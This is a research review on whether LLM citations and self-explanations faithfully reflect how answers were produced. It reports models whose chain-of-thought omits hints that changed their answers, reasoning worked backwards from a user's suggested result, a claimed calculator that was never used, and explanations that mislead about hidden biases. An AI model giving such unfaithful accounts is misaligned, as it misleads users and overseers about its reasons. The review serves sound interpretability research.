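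Duplicates are common in real documents. Yuan and colleagues found that about one in five questions in a test on long documents concerned a fact that also appeared outside the location the test had marked. Among questions about financial reports, it was 14 of 26. They then took questions that four models had answered correctly and hid first the marked location, then also every copy they had found. Depending on the model, 41% to 56% of the answers stayed correct when only the marked location was hidden, but not when the copies were hidden too. The samples were small, with 25 to 32 answers per model.

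### When the model already knows the fact

What a model learned in training can act as another copy of a passage, and removing text from the prompt does not remove that copy. Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026) compared attribution scores before and after further training on some of the same material in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*. With four methods, including ContextCite, the ranking of the passages changed considerably. They regard this as a failure, because a passage that supports the answer should get credit whether or not the model already knows the fact.

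That is a reasonable demand if the score is meant to help a reader find evidence. But a low score may be right as a measure of cause, because the handbook made little difference if the model would have written "five" anyway. Cohen-Wang and colleagues intended ContextCite to give sources no credit for a statement that the model produced from training.

Even so, a low score is poor evidence that the model answered from training. Abbas and colleagues ran ContextCite on claims from Qwen2.5-7B after changing the numbers to establish where each claim came from. ContextCite did no better than chance at telling whether a claim came from training or from the passages. They also examined 220 claims that the model could produce correctly without any passages. When the passages contained a false number, the model followed the passages 191 times. So if an engineer deletes the handbook chunk and the model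 still writes "five days", it may have taken the figure from the handbook when the chunk was there.

The most successful signal in Abbas and colleagues' comparison was how much the model's probabilities at the disputed number changed when the passages were removed. Averaged across the six models, this signal correctly ranks a random claim from training against a random claim from the passages about 79% of the time. But claims from training are rare, so more than half of the warnings would be false alarms. Abbas and colleagues conclude that the signal detects what the model had learned, and that detecting what it used in its answer is still an open problem.

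### How accurate citations are in products

Outsiders usually cannot edit or remove the passages inside a search product, so audits of these products mostly test correctness. *DeepTRACE* (Venkit, Mao and colleagues, 2025) audited public search engines and research agents, including Perplexity, Copilot and Gemini. Citation accuracy ranged from 40% to 80%, and large fractions of the statements were not supported by their listed sources. A language model did the judging, after the team had compared its judgments with those of human raters.

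*Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites two further tests. In DRBench, which has 100 research tasks, the cited page supported the claim in 78% of cases for OpenAI's Deep Research and 94% for Claude with search. In DRACO, whose 100 tasks come from real use of Perplexity, the best system scored 65% for citation quality. The tests use different tasks and scoring, so comparing products across them is not very informative. The figures also become outdated quickly because companies often replace the models in their products.

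Even the higher rates leave many answers with a faulty citation. If an answer has ten citations, each with a 94% chance of being correct, and the errors are independent, all ten are correct in about 54% of answers. At 80%, that falls to about 11%. Some citations link to pages that don't exist. A reader who clicks on the link will notice this at once, but has to read carefully to notice that a real page doesn't support the claim.

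### What a correct citation still gives the user

The employee can open section 7 and read that staff may carry over up to five days. If the section is in force and covers this employee, it is a good reason to believe the answer, regardless of how the model produced it. A colleague who answered from memory and then looked up the section number would have given an equally useful reference.

Abbas and colleagues disagree, arguing that a passage cannot help confirm a claim that it did not produce. This goes too far, because the handbook sets the rule whether or not the model used it. But they are partly right when the documents conflict. A model that had already settled on ten days could cite the newsletter. The employee would find "ten days" there, but this would be weak evidence, because the model had chosen the passage to match its answer. The employee would have to read far enough to see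 that the exception applied only to 2022. Even a correct link to section 7 doesn't lead to the clause that excludes fixed-term staff.

Whether the model used the source matters more when the source changes. Suppose the company reduces the limit to three days. A model that relies on the handbook will write "three", but one that answers from training may still write "five" and link to section 7. Employees can catch the mistake by opening the link, but they will miss it if they take the link itself as proof that the chatbot follows the current handbook.

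Wallat and colleagues consider faithfulness especially important in law and medicine, where readers may struggle to judge whether a complicated document supports a claim. Yet a patient who can't follow a drug study gains little from knowing that the model actually used it, because the model may have misread it. That patient needs a doctor or pharmacist who can find the study from the citation and read it.

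## When a chatbot says why it answered, is it reporting what it did?

The employee may ask the chatbot for its reasons instead of opening section 7. Suppose it replies, "I answered five days because section 7 of the handbook sets that limit. I set the newsletter aside because it covered only 2022." The employee can't tell from the wording alone whether anything that happened during the first answer influenced this explanation, even though it reads like a memory of a decision.

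### Sarkar's argument

Sarkar (2024) argues in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves* that when a chatbot says why it gave an answer, its reply is not really an explanation. The system produces the reply by running the language model again, predicting one token after another, as it did for the answer. An explanation of the process would have to draw on what produced the answer, such as the parameters, the training data or the activations (the values inside the network). If the model has no access to this information while it generates the reply, the reply can't reflect it. Sarkar calls these texts "exoplanations" because they come from outside the process they seem to describe.

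His main example is the New York lawyers who submitted a brief citing court cases that ChatGPT had invented. When one of them asked ChatGPT whether a case was real, it said yes and named two databases that supposedly contained it. A confident second answer clearly doesn't verify the first. But the lawyer had asked whether the case was real, not how ChatGPT had come up with it, so the example doesn't test the argument about access.

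Sarkar still sees a use for exoplanations, because they can give people arguments to consider for and against an answer. He suggests that chatbots first state that they can't explain their own behaviour. He also counts links to web sources as true explanations, because they rely on a separate mechanism. But that reasoning doesn't hold for the many chatbots that generate their citation markers as part of the answer.

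### What remains of the first answer

The argument holds only if the model has no access to how it reached its answer. The network can recover its earlier states from the text of the conversation, even if the program stores only that text between messages. A popular version of the argument, that a chatbot must have forgotten how it reached its answer because it keeps only the text, therefore fails.

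While a model writes, software usually stores each token's key and value vectors in a key-value cache so that later tokens can attend to them. *HybridThinker* (2026), which proposes a way to compress the cached vectors of a chain of thought, describes a model that computes the question's vectors once and keeps them throughout generation. If the software has deleted the cache by the time the employee asks "Why?", the model recomputes the vectors from the text. In today's chatbots, each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so adding a question at the end doesn't change the earlier vectors. If the same model receives the same text, the new vectors match the old ones apart from rounding.

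The tokens of the explanation can therefore attend to what the network computed when it wrote "five". This access has limits, which follow from the design of the network:

- The cache holds keys and values, but not the queries or the attention weights. It contains results of the computation, without a record of how much weight each passage received.
- A layer can attend only to vectors from the same layer at earlier tokens. Whatever the network worked out in its last few layers is available only to the last few layers of the explanation, which have little room left to turn it into words.
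- Software outside the network picks each token, often at random according to the probabilities. If "ten" had a probability of 0.11 and the software happened to pick it, chance was part of the reason, and the states contain no trace of the draw.
- The language model never received the retriever's scores or the chunks that the retriever left out. If the employee asks why the system chose the handbook chunk, the model can only guess.

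Some products may also remove the retrieved chunks from the conversation before the next message. The model then has to explain an answer without the text it came from.

Within these limits, a model's internal states do contain useful information. *Beyond Speedup* (2026) cites several studies in which researchers used these states to predict whether the model's answer was correct. In those studies, though, a separate program read the states. Finding out whether a model's own explanation draws on them requires experiments.

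### Do models use this access?

A chatbot can explain its answer correctly without reporting what it did. Anyone who reads the two chunks and the answer "five days" can guess that the figure came from the handbook, and so can a model that reads its own conversation. *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025) therefore counts a self-report as introspective only if it accurately describes an internal state and that state helped cause the report. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) sets a stricter test, in which a model must describe its own state better than another model can from the same text.

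The state in that test was the sampling temperature, a setting that controls how random the choice of tokens is. Each model wrote a sentence and judged whether its temperature was high or low, and other models made the same judgment from the prompt and the sentence. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports that models judged their own temperature no better than they judged that of other models. However, temperature is a poor test of access to internal states because the software applies it after the network has finished computing. The network could only infer it from how improbable the chosen tokens were.

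Researchers have had more success by training models to explain themselves. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) trained models to predict facts about a target model's processing, including what would happen if part of the input were removed. The target model learned to explain itself better than other models did, even when the others were more capable. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) objects that a model has an advantage with its own vectors because another model must first learn to translate them. It says this isn't introspection in the psychological sense.

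That objection hardly matters to the employee, who would welcome an accurate explanation whatever psychologists call it. It matters more that the models often lacked the ability until researchers trained them, so the result doesn't carry over to an ordinary chatbot. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the evidence on privileged access mixed. Some of that evidence concerns whether models can predict their own behaviour, which a model could do without describing how it produced any particular answer.

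### Reasoning written before the answer

Sarkar holds that it doesn't matter whether the user asks for the explanation with the answer or afterwards. That is plausible for his example, "What is the capital of France? Explain your answer", if the model writes "Paris" first. But it isn't plausible when the model writes a chain of thought first, because that reasoning can help cause the answer, and an explanation written afterwards can't.

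But reasoning that comes before an answer doesn't necessarily affect it. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) tests for this by cutting the reasoning short after each sentence and asking the model for its answer. Suppose the leave chatbot writes four sentences of reasoning and then "five days". If it also answers "five days" after one, two or three sentences, the later sentences probably made no difference. The paper calls reasoning *post-hoc* if the model generates it after the conclusion is settled, but adds that such reasoning can still be faithful. For example, the network may have rejected the newsletter because of its date before writing anything, and then written down that reason.

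*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) found that a model's final answer could often be read from its internal vectors before it began reasoning. The researchers averaged the vectors from runs that led to one answer and subtracted the average from runs that led to another. When they shifted the model's vectors along the direction of this difference, the model changed its answer and wrote reasoning to go with the new one. Sometimes the reasoning contained invented facts that supported the wrong answer. In other cases the facts were true but the conclusion didn't follow from them, and quite often the facts were false and the conclusion didn't follow either.

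The same thing can happen without any interference. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) tested 15 leading models and one pretrained model on pairs of opposite questions, such as whether X is larger than Y and whether Y is larger than X. Sometimes a model answered no to both and switched its arguments to justify each answer. In some cases it kept the facts for one question and altered them for the other, which suggests that the change of wording wasn't simply leading it to recall different facts. The tendency was also partly detectable inside the network before the reasoning started.

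### Hints that models leave out

Another way to test a chain of thought is to plant something in the prompt that changes the answer and check whether the reasoning mentions it. Turpin and colleagues introduced this design in 2023, in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. In one version, they arranged the worked examples in the prompt so that the correct answer was always the first option. Models began to favour the first option on new questions, but their reasoning gave other reasons for the choice and didn't mention the pattern.

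Chen and colleagues (2025) applied the design to models trained to reason at length, in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They used six kinds of hint in multiple-choice questions, such as an answer suggested by the user or one hidden in the question's metadata, and counted only cases where the hint had changed the answer. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) gives the main results. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint was longer on average, so length does not indicate that a model has disclosed the hint. When further training rewarded the models for answers that exploited hints, the models came to rely heavily on the hints but mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

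Young repeated the test on 12 models whose parameters are public, using 498 questions and the same six kinds of hint. The rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's training method predicted its rate better than its size did. The rates depend partly on what counts as mentioning a hint. Three methods of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart, and for hints about the user's own opinion, two of the methods agreed barely more often than chance.

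In Young's keyword search, about 87.5% of the reasoning texts acknowledged the hint, but only about 28.6% of the final answers did. Young concludes that models recognise the influence and systematically suppress it. The figures don't establish this, because a final answer is usually a short summary that leaves out most of the reasoning, so it could omit the hint without any suppression. Still, the employee who reads only the final answer will usually miss the factor that changed it.

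Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that reasoning that leaves out a hint may only be incomplete. No short text can list everything that influenced a network, and reasoning that omits the hint may still describe other steps correctly. In their tests on three small models, at least 80% of the reasoning chains that followed a hint didn't mention it. When they replaced each of these chains with three dots, the answer changed in over 20% of cases in many settings, and in up to 60% in one, so the model had been using the text. They also found that a hint can influence the answer through the reasoning without being mentioned in it. For example, it may affect which facts the model focuses on as it reasons.

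Their second argument is weaker. They had each model generate many chains for the same question and estimated the probability that at least one of k chains mentions the hint. With n chains, of which c mention it, the estimate is

faithful@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is again the number of ways to choose k items from n. When the hint was a professor's opinion, one model reached almost 0.9 for k = 16, which Zaman and Srivastava take as a sign of incompleteness rather than unfaithfulness. But this measure rises quickly even if mentions are rare. A model that mentions the hint in one chain out of ten will do so at least once in 16 independent chains about 81% of the time. A user normally gets one chain. For hints in metadata or in a visual pattern, extra attempts made little difference.

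A hint test measures whether the written reasoning mentions one factor that the researchers know affected the answer. Zaman and Srivastava are right that it doesn't measure how much of the reasoning is accurate. But that factor is the main thing to know for someone who asks why the chatbot gave this answer and not another. If the chatbot answered "ten days" because the employee had written "I think it's ten", an accurate summary of the handbook that left this out would be a poor explanation.

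### Factors that nobody planted

Hint tests use artificial clues, so they can't show which factors models leave out in ordinary use. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, look for such factors in decisions about job applicants, loans and university admissions:

1. A language model reads 30 of the inputs, such as loan applications, and suggests factors that might affect the decision.
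2. For each factor, a program creates two versions of every application, one that includes or emphasises the factor and one that doesn't. The model under test decides on both.
3. The researchers count the pairs in which the two decisions differ. If b pairs differ in one direction and c in the other, they use McNemar's test, whose basic form is (b − c)² / (b + c). A factor with no effect should produce roughly equal numbers, and so a small result.
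4. Another language model checks whether the reasoning in these pairs gives the factor as a ground for the decision. If it does so in more than 30% of them, the researchers drop the factor, since the model has been open about it.

The tests covered seven models. Claude Sonnet 4 approved loans 3.7 percentage points more often when a sentence in the application gave the applicant a minority religion. Its reasoning cited religion in 12.4% of the pairs of applications that received different decisions. In one pair with identical finances, the model treated the applicant's debts as a decisive problem in one version and as outweighed by good credit in the other. Two of Google's Gemma models favored formally written loan applications, by 3.3 and 4.4 points. QwQ-32B favored job candidates who spoke Spanish, by 4 points, although the job description didn't mention languages. Grok 4.1 Fast discussed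 such factors openly far more often than the other models.

To check the method, the researchers instructed a Gemma model to favour certain applicants and either hide or state that preference. The method detected 34 of the 40 hidden preferences and correctly excluded all 40 stated ones.

This design shows what influences a model over thousands of decisions, but much less about any single decision. With 2,500 applications, 3.7 points is a surplus of about 92 approvals. That surplus and the reported significance level imply roughly 350 pairs with different decisions, about 220 in favour of the minority religion and 130 against. If chance and small changes of wording flip decisions equally in both directions, they account for about 260 of these pairs, where religion had no influence for the model to mention. The 12.4% therefore probably understates how often the model mentioned religion when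 it mattered, although even in the most favourable case the rate would be slightly under half.

Arcuschin and colleagues also acknowledge that the edited applications may differ in more than the intended factor, and that the model that checked the reasoning agreed with human judges 84% of the time. They use "bias" to mean any systematic influence, which need not be unfair. A bank may have good reasons to consider how well an applicant writes, but an applicant who asks why they were refused a loan would still want to know that the bank considered their writing.

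### Tracing the computation

All these tests compare only what goes into the model with what comes out. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic, which makes Claude, developed *attribution graphs* to see what the network did for one particular answer. Each graph maps the steps between a prompt and one token of the response.

The method has to deal with the fact that single units in a network rarely have one clear meaning. Besides attention, each layer of a Transformer has a part called the MLP (multi-layer perceptron), which processes each token's vector separately, and a typical unit in it responds to many unrelated things. The researchers proceed as follows:

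1. **Build a replacement model.** They train a second network to reproduce the outputs of the MLPs using a large set of *features*. Training penalises the network for using many features at once, so only about a hundred are active at each token. Many correspond to something that people can recognise, such as Texas or a number ending in 6.
2. **Fit it to one prompt.** They copy the attention weights from the original model and hold them fixed. They also add error terms for whatever the features fail to reproduce. On this prompt, the combination now gives exactly the same output as the original.
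3. **Compute the links.** The link from feature s to feature t is the activity of s times the weight between them, A = aₛ · wₛₜ. The input to a feature is the sum of its incoming links. If one feature has an activity of 2 and a weight of 0.4, another has 1 and 0.3, and an error term adds −0.1, the total is 0.8 + 0.3 − 0.1 = 1.
4. **Simplify.** A program removes the features and links that matter least to the output. This typically cuts the number of features and other nodes to a tenth and loses about 20% of the behaviour explained. People then group features with similar meanings by hand.
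5. **Check by intervention.** The researchers return to the original model, suppress a group of features and see whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

The last step is essential because the first four describe the replacement, which may reach the same output by a different route.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied the method, with 30 million features, to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model released in October 2024. The model completed "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In the graph, Dallas features activated Texas features, which combined with features for "capital" to produce the answer, but Dallas also had a direct link to Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with ones for California, the model answered "Sacramento".

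### How the model added 36 and 59

When asked for 36 + 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku answered 95. The graph shows parallel paths from the two numbers to the answer:

| Path | Input | Intermediate step | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rough size | a number near 36 and one near 60 | a stored association for sums of about this size | the sum is near 92 |
| Last digit | one number ends in 6, the other in 9 | a stored association for 6 and 9 | the sum ends in 5 |

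The paths combine at the end to give 95, the only number close to 92 that ends in 5. No step carries a 1 from the ones column to the tens column, because the path for rough size already includes what the carried 1 would add.

Ameisen and colleagues checked this by suppressing groups of features. Without the features for "ends in 6", the model answered 98, which kept the tens digit but had the last digit that 9 + 9 would give. Without the features for "ends in 9", it answered 91, although the same reasoning would predict 92. The results are therefore stronger evidence that the model uses two separate paths than they are for the details of either path.

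Lindsey and colleagues then asked the model how it got the answer. It wrote that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. They also traced how the model produced 95 in this longer conversation and found the same features as before. The explanation describes the method children learn at school. Only the part about 6 and 9 making a number ending in 5 resembles anything in the graph.

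The explanation is still a good reason to believe that 36 + 59 is 95, because anyone can follow the steps and check the result. It shows why the answer is correct, but it doesn't explain why the model gave it. The model may also have treated "how did you get that?" as a request for a method, as a teacher might when a pupil asks.

Lindsey and colleagues trace the mismatch to training. Training adjusted the model's parameters until its sums were right, but the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text. Neither process requires the explanation to describe how the model computed the sum. This one case supports Sarkar's conclusion but not his reasoning, because the states from which the model had computed 95 were available to it when it wrote the explanation, and it still gave the textbook method.

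The researchers also traced the reasoning a model writes before its answer, and found that it sometimes matched the model's computation and sometimes apparently didn't. When a problem required the square root of 0.64, the model wrote that it was computing the root, and the graph showed it doing so. When a problem required the cosine of 23,423, the model wrote that it had used a calculator, which it didn't have. The graph showed no sign of a real calculation, although the researchers' method may have missed one.

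In a third problem, the model had to multiply that cosine by 5, and the user said the result should be 4. The model wrote that the cosine was 0.8, but the graph showed that it got this number by working backwards, dividing 4 by 5. When the researchers changed the user's suggestion, the model changed its reasoning to arrive at the new number. In the square-root problem, it reached the same result whatever the user suggested. A reader with only the text would find it hard to tell real working from invented working, since both consist of plausible steps.

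### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues write that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that their published examples are the successes. Even these capture only a small part of what the model does. The replacement model also doesn't always match the original. In a test on a small model, without prompt-specific corrections, the largest replacement matched the original's next token in 50% of cases. The test excluded tokens the original got wrong or predicted with high confidence.

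The graph contains error terms, which have no known cause or meaning, wherever the features fail to reproduce the network. When the model refused one disguised request for harmful software, the researchers couldn't trace why, because nearly all the nodes for the disguised words were error terms. The graph also shows only active features, but sometimes a model answers because a feature stayed inactive. Claude 3.5 Haiku has features that lead it to reply that it can't answer, and recognising a famous name suppresses them. A graph of the answer doesn't show this suppression unless someone looks for it.

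People also mislabel features. Even in addition, where researchers could check every pair of numbers up to 99, they first labeled a "6 plus 9" feature as "the sum ends in 5". They expect more such mistakes with vaguer ideas. The interventions are also a coarse check. Ameisen and colleagues could predict the effects of a change reasonably well a few layers later, but much less well many layers later.

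For a chatbot that answers from documents, the method's most important gap is that it copies the attention weights without explaining them. In one example, the model was asked which of three options was the year the Second World War ended, and it correctly chose B. The graph showed that it had picked up the letter B from the correct option, but not how it had recognised that option as correct. Similarly, a graph for the leave answer would probably link "five" in the answer to "five" in the handbook without showing why the model attended to that word rather than to "ten" in the newsletter, which is what the employee wants to know.

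Since 2025, other researchers have made the method easier to use. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) uses an open tool called circuit-tracer and limits each graph to the 7,500 most influential features to fit in memory. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) automates much of the grouping that people had done by hand. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) extends the graphs to a model that also processes images but, like *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, still holds attention fixed. *CLT-Forge* (2026), a software library for training replacement models, cites newer work on tracing attention through pairs of features. Ameisen and colleagues had proposed this direction, but warned that the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of features.

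## How well do a model's explanations predict what it will do?

Attribution graphs require access to the network and a lot of manual work, so researchers can't use them to check thousands of explanations. An easier test is whether an explanation helps someone predict the model's answers to similar questions. Suppose the leave chatbot tells an employee that she can carry over five days because she has a permanent contract. A colleague on a fixed-term contract will expect a different answer. If he asks and also gets "five days", the explanation has misled him, regardless of what happened inside the network.

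Researchers use "simulatability" to mean how well a model's explanations predict what it will do. *Self-CTRL* (2026) gives the example of a model whose explanation is that it refuses prompts exactly when they contain the word "bomb". The rule is a poor one, but if the explanation is accurate, a reader can predict which harmless requests the model will refuse and which harmful ones it will answer.

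### How much an explanation improves predictions

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, make the strongest case so far that self-explanations contain real information about a model's behaviour. They used yes/no questions about short descriptions of people, such as whether a patient has heart disease or an employee is likely to leave. The test has five steps:

1. The model under test answers a question and explains its answer, in random order.
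2. The researchers pick a similar case from the same dataset, which differs in one or two features, such as the patient's age.
3. Another model, the predictor, sees the first case, the answer and the new case. It predicts how the first model will answer the new case.
4. The predictor repeats the prediction, this time with the explanation.
5. The first model answers the new case, and the researchers check both predictions.

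The predictor can often guess correctly without an explanation, since a small change usually leaves the answer the same. Mayne and colleagues therefore measure how much of the possible improvement the explanation delivers, which they call the *normalized simulatability gain*:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If explanations raise accuracy from 0.70 to 0.79, the gain is 0.09/0.30 = 0.30. A gain of 1 means the predictions become perfect, 0 means the explanations don't help, and a negative value means they mislead.

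The researchers tested 18 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families on 7,000 pairs of cases from seven datasets, and averaged the results over five predictors. Explanations from every model helped, with gains of 11.0% to 36.5%, or 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points of plain accuracy. Larger Qwen models gave more useful explanations than smaller ones, but the commercial models showed no clear trend. The subject mattered more, with an average gain of 42.8% for diabetes and 6.0% for moral dilemmas.

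No explanation can make a model fully predictable if its answers vary from one run to the next. To measure this effect, the researchers had two models answer the questions repeatedly. For Qwen3-32B, a predictor that always picked the model's most likely answer would have achieved a gain of 77.8%, while the explanations achieved 35.6%. For the largest Gemma model, the figures were 91.0% and 34.9%. Random variation in the answers therefore does not account for most of the shortfall.

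Hong and Roth (2026) similarly compared predictions made with and without explanations in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* According to Mayne and colleagues, the results were also positive, but the experiment covered one subject area and used variants written by a language model.

The benefit may not extend to less orderly tasks. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) looked at open-ended prompts on which a model had made a mistake or behaved unusually. None of the five predictors, including Claude Opus 4.8, did better when given explanations from a small Qwen model or a much larger one. These cases were harder by design, but they are also the ones users are most likely to want explained.

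### When the explanation points the wrong way

In one of Mayne and colleagues' moral dilemmas, a vehicle would kill four men if it went straight on and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight on, explaining that the numbers were equal, so it followed the principle of not taking active measures. When the genders were swapped, so that going straight on would kill the women, the model chose to swerve into the men. Anyone relying on its stated principle would have predicted that it would go straight on again.

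Each model answered each question only once, so the reversal could be chance. But Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly on the same question, which makes the victims' gender a more likely cause.

Mayne and colleagues call an explanation *highly misleading* if all five predictors make the wrong prediction after reading it. This happened in about 5% to 15% of cases, most often with the smallest models. The rate was 7.7% for GPT-5.2 and 6.4% for Claude Opus 4.5. Some of these predictions might have been wrong even without the explanation, so explanations may cause these errors less often than the rates indicate.

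The researchers also checked which changes to a case made misleading explanations more likely. When models judged people's incomes, changes to education and occupation raised the risk, but changes to race, sex and age did not. Mayne and colleagues conclude that models mostly struggle to describe how they use relevant facts, and that hiding social bias plays little part. This is reasonable as an average, but if changing a person's race rarely alters a model's answer, explanations that leave race out will rarely mislead a predictor, and the few people affected will barely affect the figures.

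### Self-knowledge or a sensible guess

An explanation might help the predictor simply because it is a sensible account of the case, whichever model wrote it. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model of a different family that had given the same answer. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* had called for this kind of comparison.

| Family (three models each) | Gain with own explanation | Gain with another model's | Difference |
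|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 |

In every family, a model's own explanations helped predictors more than another model's did, even when the other model was stronger. But the other models' explanations still gave 88% to 95% of the gain. If a predictor is right 70% of the time without help, the largest difference in the table amounts to about 1.3 percentage points of accuracy. Another capable model could therefore have supplied most of the information in the explanations by looking at the case and the answer.

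Part of the remaining advantage may come from reasoning text that the model wrote before answering and the outsider never saw. The Gemma models don't write such text, and their advantage was the smallest, though still statistically reliable. Mayne and colleagues take this as evidence of introspection. A simpler possibility is that a model that gives a lot of weight to chest pain tends to do so both in its answers and in anything it writes about heart disease. Its explanation can then predict its next answer better than an outsider's can, even if the explanation uses nothing from the computation that produced the first answer.

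### Predicting without describing the mechanism

An explanation can help people predict a model's answers even if it describes the process incorrectly. Claude described its addition as the method taught in school. That method predicts Claude's correct sums, although the network adds in a different way. A complete list of the network's parameters would describe the process exactly, but it wouldn't help a human reader predict anything.

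Faithful explanations often produce a high gain, but unfaithful ones can too. A high gain is therefore some evidence of faithfulness in Jacovi and Goldberg's sense, but weaker evidence for cases unlike those tested. For example, two mechanisms can give the same output whenever one or two features change, but different outputs when five do.

Whether it is enough for an explanation to predict the chatbot's answers depends on what the person needs. The colleague on a fixed-term contract wants to know whether the chatbot would answer him differently, so a reliable prediction is enough. An engineer who has to stop the chatbot from using an old newsletter needs to know what caused the error.

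### Objections to tests that change the input

*From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) argues that the usual tests of faithfulness don't suit language models. Many of these tests remove or change part of the input and check whether the output changes as the explanation implies. The paper raises three objections.

- **Varying outputs.** The same model can give different answers and different explanations for the same input, so a single run proves little.
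- **Sensitivity to wording.** Removing a comma can change an answer. Two inputs that look alike to a person may not be alike for the model, and an explanation can hardly list every comma.
- **Stored knowledge.** A model may ignore the input and answer from what it learned in training. Some models still predict the sentiment of a text after researchers have removed every word that expresses one.

Researchers need repeated runs to meet the first objection, and they can allow for it with upper limits like those Mayne and colleagues use. The second is harder to meet, because if the leave chatbot's answer changed when a colleague left out a comma, the test would count the explanation as wrong for not mentioning his contract. Mayne and colleagues reduce this problem by using the same template for every case and real records instead of invented edits. Their conclusions held when they varied the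 prompts.

The third objection partly supports the tests it criticizes. Herrewijnen and colleagues accept that if an explanation credits certain words and the answer stays the same without them, this can count as evidence against the explanation. The evidence is only moderate because a model may use a passage when it is present and rely on its training when the passage is missing, as in Abbas and colleagues' experiments. Replacing one patient's age with another's avoids this problem because the model always has a complete case to judge.

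Herrewijnen and colleagues propose that researchers judge explanations by their *actionability* as well as their faithfulness. Actionability means how well an explanation helps people make decisions and act on them. A medical chatbot, for example, could set out the evidence for and against several diagnoses and leave the choice to the doctor. Herrewijnen and colleagues also write that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation.

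That condition is too strict for their own example, because the doctor can check the evidence against the patient's records, just as the employee can check an answer against section 7. Faithfulness does matter for other actions they mention, such as auditing and debugging. A bank that tells a refused applicant to reduce her debts has given her bad advice if the model turned her down for another reason.

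### What models can report about their own states

The small advantage in Mayne and colleagues' comparison would be easier to interpret if there were evidence that models have information about themselves that outsiders lack. Binder, Chua and colleagues tested this in *Looking Inward* (2024) by asking models about their hypothetical outputs, with questions such as "What would be the second character of your response?" or whether the number it gave would be even. They trained one model to predict its own behaviour from 30,000 examples, and trained a second model on the same examples to predict the first. On new datasets, Llama 3.1 70B was 17 percentage points more accurate at predicting its own behaviour than GPT-4o was at predicting Llama's.

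When the researchers changed a model's behaviour through further training, its predictions changed to match, although nobody had given it examples of predictions about the new behaviour. This is good evidence that the predictions didn't come only from memorised facts.

The ability was limited, however. Before training, the models were about as accurate as always guessing the most common answer. Training raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 32.6% to 49.4%, but the models still failed on longer outputs such as stories. Binder and colleagues suggest that a model may work out the start of its answer internally and then report a property of it. A chatbot that answers questions about leave could predict in this way that it would write "five" without being able to report why.

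Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, directly tested models' reports about their internal states. He recorded a model's activations for a text in capital letters and subtracted its activations for a control text. He then added the difference to the model's activations during an unrelated conversation and asked the model whether it detected an injected thought. Claude Opus 4.1 said it did and connected the thought with loudness or shouting. It said this before writing anything from which it could have guessed the concept.

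*Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* counts a report as introspective only if it is accurate and depends causally on the state it describes. Lindsey requires this too, and adds two conditions. The state must influence the report internally, not through text the model has already written. The model must also represent the fact that it is in that state, and not merely turn an impulse to write "love" into the word "love". His experiments give only indirect evidence that models meet this last condition.

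At the best layer and strength of injection, Opus 4 and 4.1 correctly reported the injected thought in about 20% of trials. According to *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), they almost never reported a thought when Lindsey hadn't injected one. Even the successful reports contained details he couldn't verify, such as describing the thought as "overly intense". He describes the ability as highly unreliable, and the set-up is unlike normal use.

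Another of Lindsey's experiments is closer to a user asking "Why did you write that?" He inserted the word "bread" into a model's response where it didn't belong, and when he asked about it, the model called it an accident. When he also added the activity pattern for "bread" to the model's earlier activations, the model accepted the word as intended. So the model used its earlier internal states to answer, and those states could also lead it to claim it had intended a word it hadn't chosen.

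*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* cites two later studies. In the first, Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald repeated the injection experiment on open models and examined a rival explanation, that a model detects only that the text is improbable given its altered state. In the second, light further training raised detection to up to 95.5%, and the models correctly named 71.2% of concepts they hadn't seen in training. This result doesn't establish whether trained models would be equally good at reporting states that arise naturally.

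### The small part of the network that reaches words

If models can report some states, it helps to know which ones. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for internal patterns that a model is ready to put into words, mainly in Claude Sonnet 4.5. They used the Jacobian, the same kind of table of sensitivities that Möller and colleagues used for similarity scores. For each layer ℓ, they computed how a small change in the vector at one token t would affect the final layer's vectors at that token and every later one, t′. They averaged the results over positions and a thousand prompts:

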